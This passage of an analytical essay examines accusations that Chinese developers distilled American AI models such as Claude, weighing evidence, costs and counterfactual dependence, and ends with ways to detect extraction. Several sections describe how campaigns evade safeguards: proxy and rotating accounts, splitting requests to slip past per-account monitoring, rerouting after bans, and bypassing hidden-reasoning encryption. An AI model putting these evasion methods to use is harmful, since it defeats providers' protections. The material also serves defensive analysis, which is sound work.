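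Anthropic's commercial interest in making the accusation is less clear than its policy interest. Osmonbekov (2026), writing in Fortune, connected the Alibaba dispute with Anthropic's stock-market plans and with whether a leading developer can defend its advantage. A company about to sell shares gains nothing by telling investors that rivals can copy its product, or that its safeguards let through 151 million exchanges in three months. Those admissions make it more believable that the copying happened. They lend less support to the claim that Chinese progress depends on the copying, because that claim helps Anthropic's case in Washington.

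The administration also has mixed interests. Accusing China supports the administration's technology policy, but Axios pointed out that the April memo could complicate President Trump's coming visit to Beijing.

Neither company has had to prove its claims to a judge. In Caixin Global's *AI Distillation in China Leaves US Tech Giants at Odds* (2026), a Chinese intellectual property specialist said that American companies had lobbied instead of suing because neither country's law clearly defines distillation.

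### Release dates and the joint advisory

The US government's most detailed accusation is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), by the National Security Agency, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. The agencies say that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu (known abroad as Z.ai) have extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024.

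The agencies name StepFun, which Anthropic does not, and omit Xiaomi and SenseTime, which Anthropic names. The agencies therefore probably had some information besides what Anthropic published. They may also have relied on the same American companies for much of their information, so the two lists may not be independent evidence about the five developers they both name.

The agencies list 12 teacher models that they say DeepSeek used "between late 2024 and mid-2025" to train R1 and V3. But DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 in January 2025, before most of those models existed.

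| Teacher on the agencies' list | First available | First DeepSeek release it could plausibly have helped |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, GPT-4o | 2023 and 2024 | Original V3 and R1 |
| Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash previews, GPT-4 Nano | February to April 2025 | Updated R1, May 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4 | May and July 2025 | V3.1, August 2025 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | August and September 2025 | V3.2, December 2025 |

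The twelfth entry, "GPT-4 Mini", could be either of two OpenAI models, one from 2024 and one from 2025. At most three of the 12 could have contributed to the original R1.

Later versions explain part of the mismatch, since DeepSeek kept the names R1 and V3 through several updates and the agencies may have meant the whole families. But that doesn't explain the period they give, because the last three teachers came out in August and September, after mid-2025. The agencies may have listed every American model that DeepSeek's accounts had used, and then named them all as teachers of its two best-known products.

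The list also omits o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model and the most obvious teacher for R1, so it offers little support for the popular belief that R1 got its reasoning ability from OpenAI. Yusuf Mahmood of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, told a House committee in April that DeepSeek had created R1 through a distillation attack. He cited a paper in which DeepSeek described using external data to improve the model. External data can come from many places, so this is weak evidence for such a definite claim.

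The advisory has smaller oddities elsewhere. The teachers it lists for Moonshot include gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI gives away, so using it would require no deception. It lists "Gemini 2.5 Flash-Image" and "Nano Banana" as separate teachers, though both are names for the same Google model. MiniMax supposedly improved its M2 model with Gemini 3 Pro, which came out about three weeks after M2, so only a later version could have benefited. These mistakes suggest that the agencies compiled the lists loosely and that no single pairing of teacher and student deserves much weight without other evidence, but they don't show that the campaigns didn't happen.

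The agencies also dispute DeepSeek's claim that it trained V3 for $5.6 million, calling the figure misleading because it leaves out the true cost of distilled data. DeepSeek probably paid little for such data. Even at the high price of $60 per million tokens, 4 billion tokens would cost $240,000, or about 4% of the published figure. The true cost is far larger if it includes what American companies spent building the teacher models, but developers don't usually count such costs for any outside knowledge they use.

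The advisory's boldest claim is that distillation is the "critical core" of how these companies develop models. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. A large campaign shows that a company badly wants the answers, but how much it benefits depends on the rest of its training, for which the agencies give no measurements. They are more careful about the Chinese state, saying only that the companies acted "likely with Chinese government awareness". The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes that a government can be aware of such campaigns without directing them.

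### Did Kimi K3 learn from Claude Fable 5?

The loudest dispute began on 22 July, six days after Moonshot released Kimi K3, when Kratsios accused the company of large-scale distillation of Claude Fable 5. Fable 5 was then Anthropic's most powerful model on general sale. Chow (2026) reported in *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic* that Kratsios presented no evidence that K3 had been trained on Fable's outputs. According to CyberScoop, he also did not explain how the government had reached this conclusion.

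Kratsios also said that Moonshot had built an internal platform for distilling American models, the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn reported in *白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼* (2026). Such a platform would be good evidence of intent, but it would not show which teacher models K3 had learned from. He also accused Moonshot of obtaining restricted Nvidia chips abroad. If it did, the extra computing power could explain some of the ability he attributed to distillation.

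Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied the next day. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes him as saying that Fable went public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so the company must have trained "a brand new frontier model in JUST 15 DAYS", for which he suggested a Guinness World Record.

Xian's dates leave out part of Fable 5's release history. Anthropic first released the model on 9 June, according to a notice to Claude that Willison (2026) reproduces. It withdrew Fable three days later, when the American government placed export controls on it, and restored access on 1 July (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). K3 therefore came out 37 days after Fable's first release, and Fable was on sale for about 18 of those days.

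Three days in June could have been enough to collect useful data. Moonshot would have gathered about 750,000 exchanges at its average rate for May to July, close to the 800,000 examples that DeepSeek used for its Qwen students. MiniMax allegedly redirected its requests to a new Claude model within a day, so a quick switch is possible. Moonshot could have added Fable's answers to the fine-tuning data for an already pretrained K3, so it would not have needed to train the model from scratch.

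Using the data in time would have been much harder, because so much training follows the fine-tuning stage. Lambert therefore concludes that Fable 5 "likely had no impact" as a teacher for K3, though it could help later models. He argues from how developers normally work, not from an inspection of K3's training, so his argument makes a large contribution unlikely but doesn't rule out a small one. Moonshot might, for example, have made a last round of adjustments in July.

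In September, the NSA, CISA and the FBI repeated the accusation in stronger terms, saying that Moonshot had extracted significant Fable 5 data to train K3. They didn't say how they knew. The agencies may have intelligence they can't publish, but the errors in the release dates they gave are a reason for caution about a claim that depends heavily on dates.

Anthropic's report doesn't support the government's charge. Anthropic says only one distillation case involved its Fable or Mythos-class models, and the only attempts on Fable it describes are Zhipu's, which Zhipu eventually abandoned. Its account of Moonshot mentions Claude Opus. Anthropic has the request logs and would benefit from confirming the charge, so its failure to do so is evidence against it. This evidence is not conclusive, because Anthropic presents its cases as examples and may have withheld some findings.

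The same report makes Opus a more plausible teacher. If Moonshot's 23 million exchanges were spread evenly from May to July, about 19 million came before K3's release, many of them early enough to use. Another 3.4 million Moonshot exchanges predate these. But Anthropic doesn't link any of this traffic to K3 by name.

OpenAI took longer to reach a view. In July its president, Greg Brockman, called K3 "pretty good" and said it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained it on OpenAI's outputs (The Next Web, *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*). On 30 September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of distilling its models on a wide scale (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). The campaign used a new way around the encryption that hides a model's reasoning. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in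 distillation attack*, noted that OpenAI blamed people associated with Moonshot for only part of the activity and offered no hard evidence of the connection.

*OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign* (Downing, 2026) reports only 16,000 extraction requests across 4,000 accounts, or four per account. DeepSeek used about fifty times as many examples to train its Qwen students. The requests might have been a trial run. Anthropic describes an unnamed developer that tested more than 12,000 requests, each with a different technique, and then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. OpenAI began disrupting the activity in July, the month of K3's release, so these requests probably contributed little to K3.

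If Anthropic's attribution is sound, Moonshot very probably collected Claude's answers on a large scale while developing K3. The better-known claim, that K3 owes its ability to Fable 5, is poorly supported and probably wrong. K3's training records could settle the matter, but only Moonshot has them.

### Replies from the companies and Beijing

The accused companies have mostly stayed silent, and none of the six named by the American agencies answered The Next Web's requests for comment. Liu Chang, a spokesman for the Chinese embassy, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development. The companies' silence is weak evidence of guilt, because a company facing possible sanctions has good legal reasons to say nothing whether or not the accusations are true.

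On 27 July, China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the American claims as lacking "any actual evidence" and any legal basis (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). It pointed to the extremely short interval between the American and Chinese releases, and said that Chinese models already lead the world in some skills. It also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, and called the American position a double standard.

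The point about the interval is fair for Fable 5 but does not apply to older teachers such as Opus. Skills in which Chinese models lead must come at least partly from elsewhere, though a student can beat its teacher at some tasks. The ministry spoke before the September reports appeared, so it could not have addressed the relayed customer requests or the figures for May to July.

Chinese state media have questioned the accusers' motives. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026), a Global Times article, quotes Tian Feng, who attributes the charge against Alibaba to anxiety about losing technological dominance. Three months later, Anthropic accused SenseTime, where Tian used to run a research institute, of illicit distillation, so he may have an interest of his own. His point about motives also doesn't address whether Alibaba sent the requests.

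Independent critics have disputed the language of the accusations about K3 as much as the facts. Several AI experts whom Shen cites called the accusations "political" and "reckless", and pointed out that copyright doesn't protect a model's output. The copyright argument concerns whether distillation is theft. It could be right even if Moonshot broke Anthropic's rules and used false accounts.

### Laggards outside China

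The Commerce Ministry named no American companies, but one example is Thinking Machines, which used data from Kimi K2.5 to start fine-tuning Inkling. Sequoia Capital stresses that this was lawful because K2.5 is open-weight, while the terms for GPT and Claude forbid the equivalent use. Although this was not illicit distillation, it shows that an American laggard also finds it worthwhile to learn from a competitor's model.

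Open Chinese models have become a common starting point for other developers. Sequoia cites a report that the share of newly adapted open models based on Alibaba's Qwen rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% by February 2026. A company that can legally learn from such models has less reason to risk copying Claude in secret. If Kimi K2.5 learned from Claude, as Anthropic's accusations suggest, some of Claude's skill may have reached Inkling through it.

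Sequoia invests in technology companies and wants leading American developers to sell training rights to approved Western firms, so it has an interest in portraying the current arrangement as unfair to them. It acknowledges that Chinese developers also have excellent researchers and substantial computing power. It thinks distillation may account for only a small share of a Chinese model's ability but a larger share of its advantage over American open models.

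Anthropic's two disclosures and the joint advisory accuse only Chinese developers. Mahmood lists xAI among the companies that have complained of distillation, and the American agencies count two of its Grok models among the teacher models. But a company can be both a victim and a copier, and the way providers look for distillation makes Western copying harder to find.

A Chinese company needs a proxy service to hide its location, and the proxy leaves signs that Anthropic knows how to look for. A Western developer can open an account in its own name. Its engineers may use Claude all day for ordinary programming, and their saved sessions would look much like the data a distiller wants.

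Suppose that five Chinese and five Western companies were distilling on the same scale, the Chinese ones through proxies and the Western ones through ordinary accounts. If providers caught 80% of the proxy users but only 20% of the others, the public record would show four Chinese cases and one Western case. Chinese developers probably do distil more, because they are short of chips and have no permitted access to the leading closed models. But the real detection rates are unknown, so the record is a poor guide to the size of the difference.

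## Could lagging developers keep pace without copying?

Even a complete list of the companies that distil would not show how much they depend on it. That takes a counterfactual, a comparison with what would have happened otherwise:

benefit of copying = lag without copying − lag with copying

Outsiders can observe how far a company lags while copying, but not how far it would lag without copying. If a company that trails by six months would trail by eight without a rival's answers, copying is a convenience, but if it would trail by 20, the company depends on copying.

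### Signs that copying is essential

The NSA, CISA and FBI hold the strongest view. They call distillation the core of the accused companies' strategy and say that it significantly shortens development and lowers the cost of training a frontier model, but they quantify neither effect. Their better evidence is their account of the systems the companies have built, which switch to another route when a provider blocks one and check whether a provider has started to degrade its answers. A company would be unlikely to maintain such systems if distillation were only an occasional supplement to its own work.

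The companies also return quickly after a ban. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributes to Alibaba, the traffic soon moved to another pool. Zhipu allegedly tried to copy Claude Fable's hacking skills, gave up because of the model's safeguards, and turned to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's best model.

This persistence shows that the companies think each new batch of answers is worth the trouble of getting it. It is weaker evidence of what they would do if they could get no more, since they might still be able to keep pace by other means.

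Dmitri Alperovitch, a co-founder of the security company CrowdStrike, makes a more modest claim than the agencies. Just Security quotes him as saying that distillation is "part of the reason for the rapid progress" of Chinese models. That is easier to defend, but distillation's contribution could still be large or small.

### What Alibaba's campaign would have cost

A company expects to gain at least as much from something as it pays for it. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges from Alibaba between May and July 2026, aimed at Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but did not publish the number of tokens or a price. If each exchange used 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, as Lambert assumed for the earlier campaigns, the total would be 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens. The list price of these models was $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens.

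| Tokens per exchange | If the model only read | If it wrote one token in five | If it only wrote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $7.6 million | $13.6 million | $37.8 million |
| 25,000 | $18.9 million | $34 million | $94.4 million |

The middle column is the most realistic, because an agent rereads far more text than it writes. Alibaba probably paid less than that. Anthropic gives a large discount on text that a customer sends repeatedly, and the American agencies say Chinese companies save money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them. Five thousand accounts with $200 monthly subscriptions would cost $3 million over three months. Anthropic also says the proxy services behind such accounts often use stolen cards and access keys, in which case someone else paid.

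Even $34 million is a small sum for Alibaba. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that the company planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years. That averages about $4.4 billion every three months, so the campaign would have cost less than 1% of the budget for the same period. A company might spend that much on a method it expected to help only slightly.

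Alibaba risked losing much more than the bill, because it is expanding its AI cloud business abroad and American sanctions could damage that business. If its managers saw a 10% chance of losing $5 billion in foreign business, the expected loss was $500 million, and they must have expected to gain at least that much. They knew about the danger by late June, when *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reported Anthropic's letter to the Senate. The campaign apparently continued after that, since Anthropic's count runs to the end of July.

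But nobody outside Alibaba knows how its managers judged the risk. They may have thought sanctions very unlikely, since no Chinese developer had yet been sanctioned for distillation. The engineers who ran the campaign may also not have consulted the people responsible for the cloud business. Large companies often make decisions without that kind of coordination, so the campaign may not show what Alibaba as a whole believed.

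Alibaba's choice of teacher is more informative. It could have generated training data with its own Qwen models or other strong open-weight models at no legal risk. If Anthropic's attribution is right, Alibaba went to the trouble of hiding thousands of accounts to get Claude's answers, so the permitted models were not a full substitute, at least for the long programming and agent tasks that the campaign targeted.

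### What the laggards invented themselves

The accused companies also publish research that others use. DeepSeek's best-known contribution is group relative policy optimisation, or GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning. The usual method had trained a second network, often about as large as the model itself, to predict how well each attempt would go. GRPO does without this network. The model attempts the same problem several times, and each attempt's score depends on how it compares with the others:

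score = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If one of four attempts succeeds and earns a reward of 1, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The successful attempt scores +1.73 and each failure scores −0.58, so training makes the successful approach more likely. When all four attempts succeed or all four fail, the comparison provides no training signal.

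DeepSeek published GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, in February 2024 and later used it to train R1. OpenAI didn't release a preview of o1 until seven months after GRPO was published, so DeepSeek did not get the method from o1, whatever it may have taken from OpenAI's answers. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) also attributes R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning. He considers Moonshot's work on agent swarms, in which many copies of a model divide up a task, homegrown too. Fedasiuk has no obvious reason to flatter these developers, since he wants the United States to be ready to sanction those that commit fraud on an industrial scale. He still expects that ending distillation would slow Chinese progress but not stop it.

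Other inventions make models cheaper to run. Normally a model compares each new token with every token before it, which takes a lot of computation in long documents. DeepSeek's sparse attention selects only the earlier tokens that matter most. If it selects 2,000 out of 100,000, the model makes a fiftieth as many full comparisons. Chan notes that Zhipu has adopted the technique. He also credits Moonshot with a design that handles up to a million tokens with much less memory, and Alibaba with going further than most in storing each weight in very few bits.

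A company can't learn how to build any of this by reading a rival's answers, but it can use these techniques and still copy heavily. The techniques mostly explain how a developer with few chips can train and run a strong model. They explain less about how the model became good at tasks like repairing software, the kind of skill the accused companies allegedly took from Claude. Chan himself lists distillation among the likely reasons Chinese developers have stayed close, along with efficiency, smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad.

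Epoch AI doubts that lagging developers can keep pace through invention alone. A new idea narrows the gap only if it helps the laggard more than the leader. If the leader has ten times as much computing power and both companies become three times as efficient, the leader's advantage is still ten to one. A shortage of chips may make researchers more inventive, and a risky idea that fails wastes less in a small training run. But testing ideas at scale takes computing power, and some of the best ideas, such as the transformer design behind today's language models, save more in larger training runs.

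The leaders also pay better. Epoch puts early-career research salaries at around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. Adjusted for the cost of living, the leaders still pay about twice as much. Epoch expects new methods to come more often from the companies with the most computing power, as scaling laws and reasoning models did. So although the laggards do original research, it probably isn't enough to offset a ten-fold disadvantage.

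### Rediscovery from public hints

A lagging developer can also imitate an idea without using the leader's model. The clearest example is AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. According to Epoch AI, a small team of academics came close to matching it within seven months, although little about its design was public. They could not have distilled it, because outsiders had no access to it at the time.

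Reasoning models spread even faster, within months of o1's release. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train, compared with a more speculative estimate of 4 × 10²⁵ for o1. This is weaker evidence than AlphaFold that developers can keep pace without copying, because OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of distilling its models. But OpenAI hid o1's reasoning traces, so a copier would have had difficulty getting the part it most needed.

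Knowing that a method works saves a lagging developer from spending computing power on the alternatives. Epoch compares this effect to the four-minute mile, which many runners managed once one had shown that it was possible. The developer still has to work out the details and train a model. If those steps take two months and three months, it will be five months behind even if it learns of the idea on the day of the leader's release, and without collecting any of the leading model's answers. Five months is well within the range of lags that researchers have measured for Chinese models, so rediscovery could explain the gap without any distillation.

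Leaders also benefit from spillovers, the free flow of knowledge from one company to another, since they read the laggards' papers and hire their researchers. Epoch therefore doubts that spillovers make up for a ten-fold difference in computing power. It points out that MiniMax and Zhipu still spent much more on computing for experiments than for final training runs, so spillovers had not eliminated that cost.

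The dates weaken this as evidence about distillation. Denain and Wu took MiniMax's spending from the year to September 2025 and Zhipu's from the year to June 2025. The American agencies date MiniMax's distillation to late 2025, and they and Anthropic attribute campaigns in 2026 to Zhipu. The accounts therefore mostly describe the two companies before the alleged copying. They do show that both had their own research programmes to fall back on. Accounts for 2026 would be a better test, because a company that relied on Claude's answers might have cut its experiments.

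### Paid experts and other teachers

Leading developers buy much of their training data from people. Companies such as Scale, Surge and Mercor pay doctors, programmers and mathematicians to solve problems and write down how they did it. A laggard could do the same, but it would cost far more than distillation. DeepSeek used 800,000 examples to train its Qwen student models. Paying experts $80 an hour to write that many, at one hour each, would cost $64 million. A model that wrote 10,000 tokens per example at $25 per million tokens would produce them for $200,000.

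This difference of more than 300 to one explains why a developer would prefer a model to experts, even if it had plenty of experts available. But the developer might still manage without a model, since experts in China might charge much less than $80 an hour and a carefully chosen set could be smaller.

Whether a company can afford the switch depends on its size. $64 million is nearly half of what MiniMax spent on research computing in a year, but only about 0.4% of a year of Alibaba's planned AI investment. Kevin Xu, who writes Interconnected, likewise thinks independent start-ups would suffer more from losing distillation than large technology companies with their own data.

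Xu observed at the time that Anthropic had accused only independent start-ups. Anthropic has since accused Alibaba and Xiaomi, and Alibaba's alleged campaign is the largest of all. This weakens his suggestion that access to other data explains who distils, but his claim about need could still be right. A large company may distil on a huge scale because it is cheap, and lose little when it has to stop, while a start-up that collects a tenth as much may have no substitute. The number of exchanges measures how much a company distils, and ranking companies by it could give almost the reverse of the order in which they depend on distillation.

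Chinese suppliers are another weak point for the start-ups. One of the teams Xu visited had tried several local data vendors and found the quality too poor to be worth the money. Xu expects better vendors to appear, but a start-up that lost access to Claude tomorrow would have to wait for them.

Open-weight models are a cheaper substitute, and American companies use them as well. *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, 2026) describes a series of launches in which prominent American developers built products on Chinese open models. For any one lagging developer, a rival's open model can replace much of what Claude provides.

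Learning from another developer's open model is a poorer substitute for copying if every laggard needs it at once. Suppose Moonshot distils Claude and releases an open model, and five other developers learn from that model instead of from Claude. Each of the five could truthfully say that it doesn't copy Anthropic. But if Moonshot lost access to Claude, all six would lose a source of new skills, although only Moonshot had opened a false account. Looking at one company at a time can therefore understate how much the whole group depends on copying. American open-weight models would still be available, but they are weaker than the closed models that the laggards want to match.

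How much would the loss set a developer back? Epoch's tentative estimate is that distillation makes computing power go several times as far. RAND's researchers cited a rate at which better methods halve the computing needed about every eight months. Together these figures give a rough conversion:

months lost = 8 × log₂(efficiency lost)

If distillation from closed models lets a lagging developer get four times as much out of its chips, the setback from losing it depends on how much of that gain substitutes can provide.

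| What the substitutes recover | Efficiency lost | Months lost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 4 times | 16 |
| Half of the advantage | 2 times | 8 |
| Most of it | 1.3 times | 3 |
| Nearly all of it | 1.1 times | 1 |

The estimates behind this table are weak, and a developer that keeps adding chips would recover sooner. The table does show that the two sides disagree mainly about the substitutes for distillation. People who call distillation the core of Chinese AI and people who call it a shortcut could agree that it saves a lot of computing, yet differ by more than a year on how long a delay losing it would cause. A company like Alibaba, which can pay for experts and run its own teacher models, seems more likely to lose a few months than a year. For an independent start-up, a loss of eight months is plausible.

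### Why a steady gap can't settle the dispute

Chinese models could trail American ones by a steady margin whether their developers were copying the leaders or improving just as fast on their own. Two imaginary companies show why the difference matters. Each is five points behind the leader on Epoch's capability index, and all three gain 14 points a year.

| | Mostly own work | Mostly copied |
|---|---|---|
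| Points a year from its own work | 12 | 4 |
| Points a year from copying | 2 | 10 |
| Gap now | 5 points | 5 points |
| Gap after a year without copying | 7 points (6 months) | 15 points (13 months) |
| The same, if the leader also slows to 7 points a year | None | 8 points |

Until the copying stops, the two companies' scores are identical. No amount of benchmark data from before that moment can tell them apart.

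Computing power is a third possible explanation. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that the gap in ability has stayed constant because the leaders' advantage in computing has stayed roughly constant. If so, the gap could soon grow, because American companies are building data centres on a scale that export controls make hard for Chinese developers to match. Tang Jie, Zhipu's co-founder and chief scientist, has said that the gap may actually be widening. A wider gap in 2027 could therefore result from a shortage of chips, even if many people took it as proof that new barriers to distillation were working.

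The last row of the table concerns a question from tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*. They want American developers to be able to slow down for safety, and ask what the gap would look like if those developers did. They divide Chinese ability into a homegrown part, from domestic chips, talent and data, and a part derived from the United States, which includes distillation, smuggled chips, espionage and purchased training environments. A company that relies mostly on its own work would catch up with a slower leader within a year, while one that relies mostly on copying would stay behind. We can't tell from the size of today's gap which would happen.

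Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, said in May 2026 that he had seen no good quantitative analysis of how much distillation contributes. The main publications since then don't provide one. SCSP added up exchanges and compared index scores in October, and the American agencies argued from scale, but neither measured the effect. Tilmanr and Schaeffer call the influence of distillation "plausibly significant", and the public evidence doesn't support a much stronger claim.

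A sudden loss of access would be much more informative, and one may have begun. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported in October that new methods had cut the amount of data harvested from Claude by around 90 to 99 percent, on early evidence. Researchers could now compare developers that had relied heavily on Claude with developers that hadn't:

effect = change in the heavy users' lag − change in the light users' lag

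Subtracting the light users' change from the heavy users' change removes the influence of factors that affect everyone, such as a tighter supply of chips. If heavy users fell four months further behind and light users one month, the estimated effect would be three months.

In practice the comparison will be hard to make. A developer that loses Claude can turn to OpenAI's or Google's models, and it may have years of stored answers. Even 1% of Alibaba's 151 million exchanges is 1.5 million, nearly twice as many examples as DeepSeek used for its Qwen students. Models take months to train, so the first affected ones would appear in 2027. Epoch's index also has margins of error several points wide, so it might show a loss of ten points a year but not two.

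It is also unclear which companies distil little. Anthropic does not accuse ByteDance or Tencent, and the agencies' advisory does not mention them, which may mean that they distil less or that they hide it better. Epoch's author guesses that ByteDance's Doubao Pro got less ability out of its training computation than the best models do, which would fit a company that distils less than its competitors. But he thinks the same of xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and ordinary inefficiency would explain all three.

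### What East German espionage did for productivity

Economists have estimated what would have happened without copying in an older case, East German industrial espionage. From 1970 to 1989, East Germany's foreign intelligence service indexed the information its informants sent from the West, and much of that index survived the regime. In *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020), Albrecht Glitz and Erik Meyersson used the index to count how much of this information each East German industry received.

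They compared these counts with the gap in total factor productivity, which is the part of an industry's output that its quantities of labour and capital don't explain. In outline, they estimated

change in the West–East gap = −β × information received + other influences

A positive β means that industries which received more information later caught up more, or fell behind less, than industries which received less. Spies might have concentrated on industries that were about to improve anyway, so Glitz and Meyersson tested many versions of the equation and added other measures of technology transfer, and the result held. They estimate that without espionage, the average productivity gap at the end of the Cold War would have been 6.3 percentage points larger.

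Most of the benefit came from relatively few high-quality pieces of information, and industries closer to the West German frontier gained more. Both findings fit research on distillation, where training on a few well-chosen answers can work better than training on many poor ones, and a weak student model learns little from a strong teacher model. They are also a reason not to infer too much from a count of 151 million exchanges.

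Glitz and Meyersson found signs that espionage crowded out East Germany's own research, even though the country gained from the secrets it stole. Some people in China have a similar worry about distillation. Stenlund (2026), in *Kina har blivit beroende av att kopiera amerikanska AI-modeller*, reports that Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, has warned that using distillation may harm the country. Zhang's company competes with the accused developers, so he has some interest in giving this warning. Stenlund also cites experts who think distillation could keep Chinese developers from reaching the frontier. The spending figures for MiniMax and Zhipu show no sign of crowding out, but they come from too early a period to rule it out.

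Western export controls kept advanced technology from East Germany, as they do from Chinese AI developers today, but East Germany's position was worse in most other respects. Its state-owned firms faced little competition, whereas Chinese AI companies compete fiercely and can quickly lose customers if they neglect research. East German spies brought home designs and documents that explain how something works, while a distiller gets only a product's behaviour, so the study is a better guide to the theft of training methods than to distillation. It also measures productivity across whole industries over two decades, so its 6.3 points can't be converted into months of AI progress. Its most useful lesson may be that sustained, well-organised copying helped measurably but still left East Germany far behind.

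### Why stealth fighters are harder to copy

Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019) that weapons have become too complex for a rising power to catch up cheaply by imitating the leader's, contrary to common belief. Before the First World War, Germany could follow Britain in building new battleships fairly quickly because it could adapt its existing industry. A modern stealth fighter has a great many parts that affect one another, and small errors in any of them can ruin its performance. Engineers learn to avoid these errors over years of building and testing, and much of what they know is never written down. China obtained a good deal of information about American aircraft, through espionage and other means, but still struggled to match their performance, especially in engines.

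Parts of AI development resemble this. Running tens of thousands of chips together for months, choosing and mixing data, and building practice environments that a model can't cheat all depend on experience that a copier can't download. This is the same obstacle Cohen and Levinthal described, and it helps explain why open projects have struggled even to switch teacher models.

But AI models are much easier to imitate than fighter jets. A file of weights is a finished product that can be copied perfectly, while a blueprint is useless without a factory. A failed AI experiment sets a lagging developer back days or weeks, while a failure in a jet engine programme can set it back years. Many AI researchers also publish their methods, which fighter designers do not. If AI were as hard to imitate as Gilli and Gilli say modern weapons are, Chinese models would be many years behind the leading ones,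 and they are not. Their argument applies much better to the machines that make advanced chips than to AI models.

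## Can a leading developer detect distillation and make it less useful?

AI models are much easier to imitate than jet engines, so a leading developer has to protect the answers it sells. It can try to detect and stop a distillation campaign while it is running, make its answers less useful as training data, or try to prove afterwards that a rival trained on them. Anthropic already does the first two, and researchers have made progress on the third, but published tests show that current defences are incomplete.

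### Why single requests look innocent

In February, Anthropic published an approximation of a prompt it had seen in distillation campaigns. The prompt instructed Claude to act as an expert data analyst and support its conclusions with complete and transparent reasoning. Any business customer might write that, but Anthropic became suspicious because hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times, all aimed at the same narrow skill.

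A lagging developer can spread its requests across many accounts so that none looks unusual. If 50,000 such requests come from 500 accounts, each account sends only 100, which a programmer with a coding assistant can easily do in a day. Yet most deployed defences analyse one account at a time, according to *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026).

Newer methods analyze many customers' requests together. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (2026) describes a detector that examines all the requests that arrive in a given period, whoever sent them. The detector first measures how much periods of honest traffic differ from one another, then raises an alarm when a new period differs by more than that.

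One way to compare windows is to convert each request into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and then average the lists. In simplified form, if a campaign makes up a share s of the requests, it moves the average by

shift = s × (campaign average − honest average)

A campaign shifts the average for a window of traffic in proportion to its share of that traffic, so one that makes up 0.5% of the window moves the average only 0.5% of the way towards its own. Legitimate traffic also shifts, for instance when a new coding tool becomes popular, so a provider that averages over all its customers could miss a large campaign. The provider is more likely to detect the campaign if it first groups accounts that seem related.

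The NSA, CISA and FBI advise providers to watch for accounts that use far more than their subscriptions would suggest, new accounts that immediately run at maximum usage, and traffic on the scale of a whole company. But honest customers also act in groups. Thirty engineers at one firm may pay with the same card, work the same hours and use the same software to send near-identical prompts. Researchers who look for networks of fake social media accounts also struggle to rule out innocent coordination.

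### Rare offenders and false alarms

Even an accurate test makes many mistakes when offenders are rare. Take a provider with a million accounts, 5,000 of which belong to distillers. Its test catches 95% of the distillers and wrongly flags 1% of the honest accounts:

5,000 × 95% = 4,750 distillers flagged

995,000 × 1% = 9,950 honest accounts flagged

Only 4,750 of the 14,700 flagged accounts, or about a third, belong to distillers. Catching every distiller would hardly change that share, because legitimate accounts outnumber distillers' accounts by 199 to one. Reducing false alarms would raise it much more.

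| Honest accounts wrongly flagged | Number | Share of flagged accounts that are guilty |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,950 | 32% |
| 0.1% | 995 | 83% |
| 0.01% | About 100 | 98% |

A provider that banned every flagged account at the 1% rate would lose about two honest customers for each distiller it stopped. Asking flagged customers to prove their identity would do much less damage. If 98% of the honest customers passed the check and 90% of the distillers failed it, the provider would ban 4,275 distillers and 199 honest customers. The other 9,751 honest customers would have to prove who they are but would keep their accounts.

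Anthropic can require an identity check when it sees signs that someone is reselling Claude or using it from an unsupported country, and it bans accounts that fail. It has also tightened checks on the education, security research and start-up programmes that people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. It tries to attribute suspicious accounts to a particular organisation instead of banning them one by one. Thousands of accounts provide stronger evidence than any single account, and the provider can then act against them all at once. A wrong attribution would hurt more people, though, particularly if the accounts came through a proxy service that also had ordinary customers.

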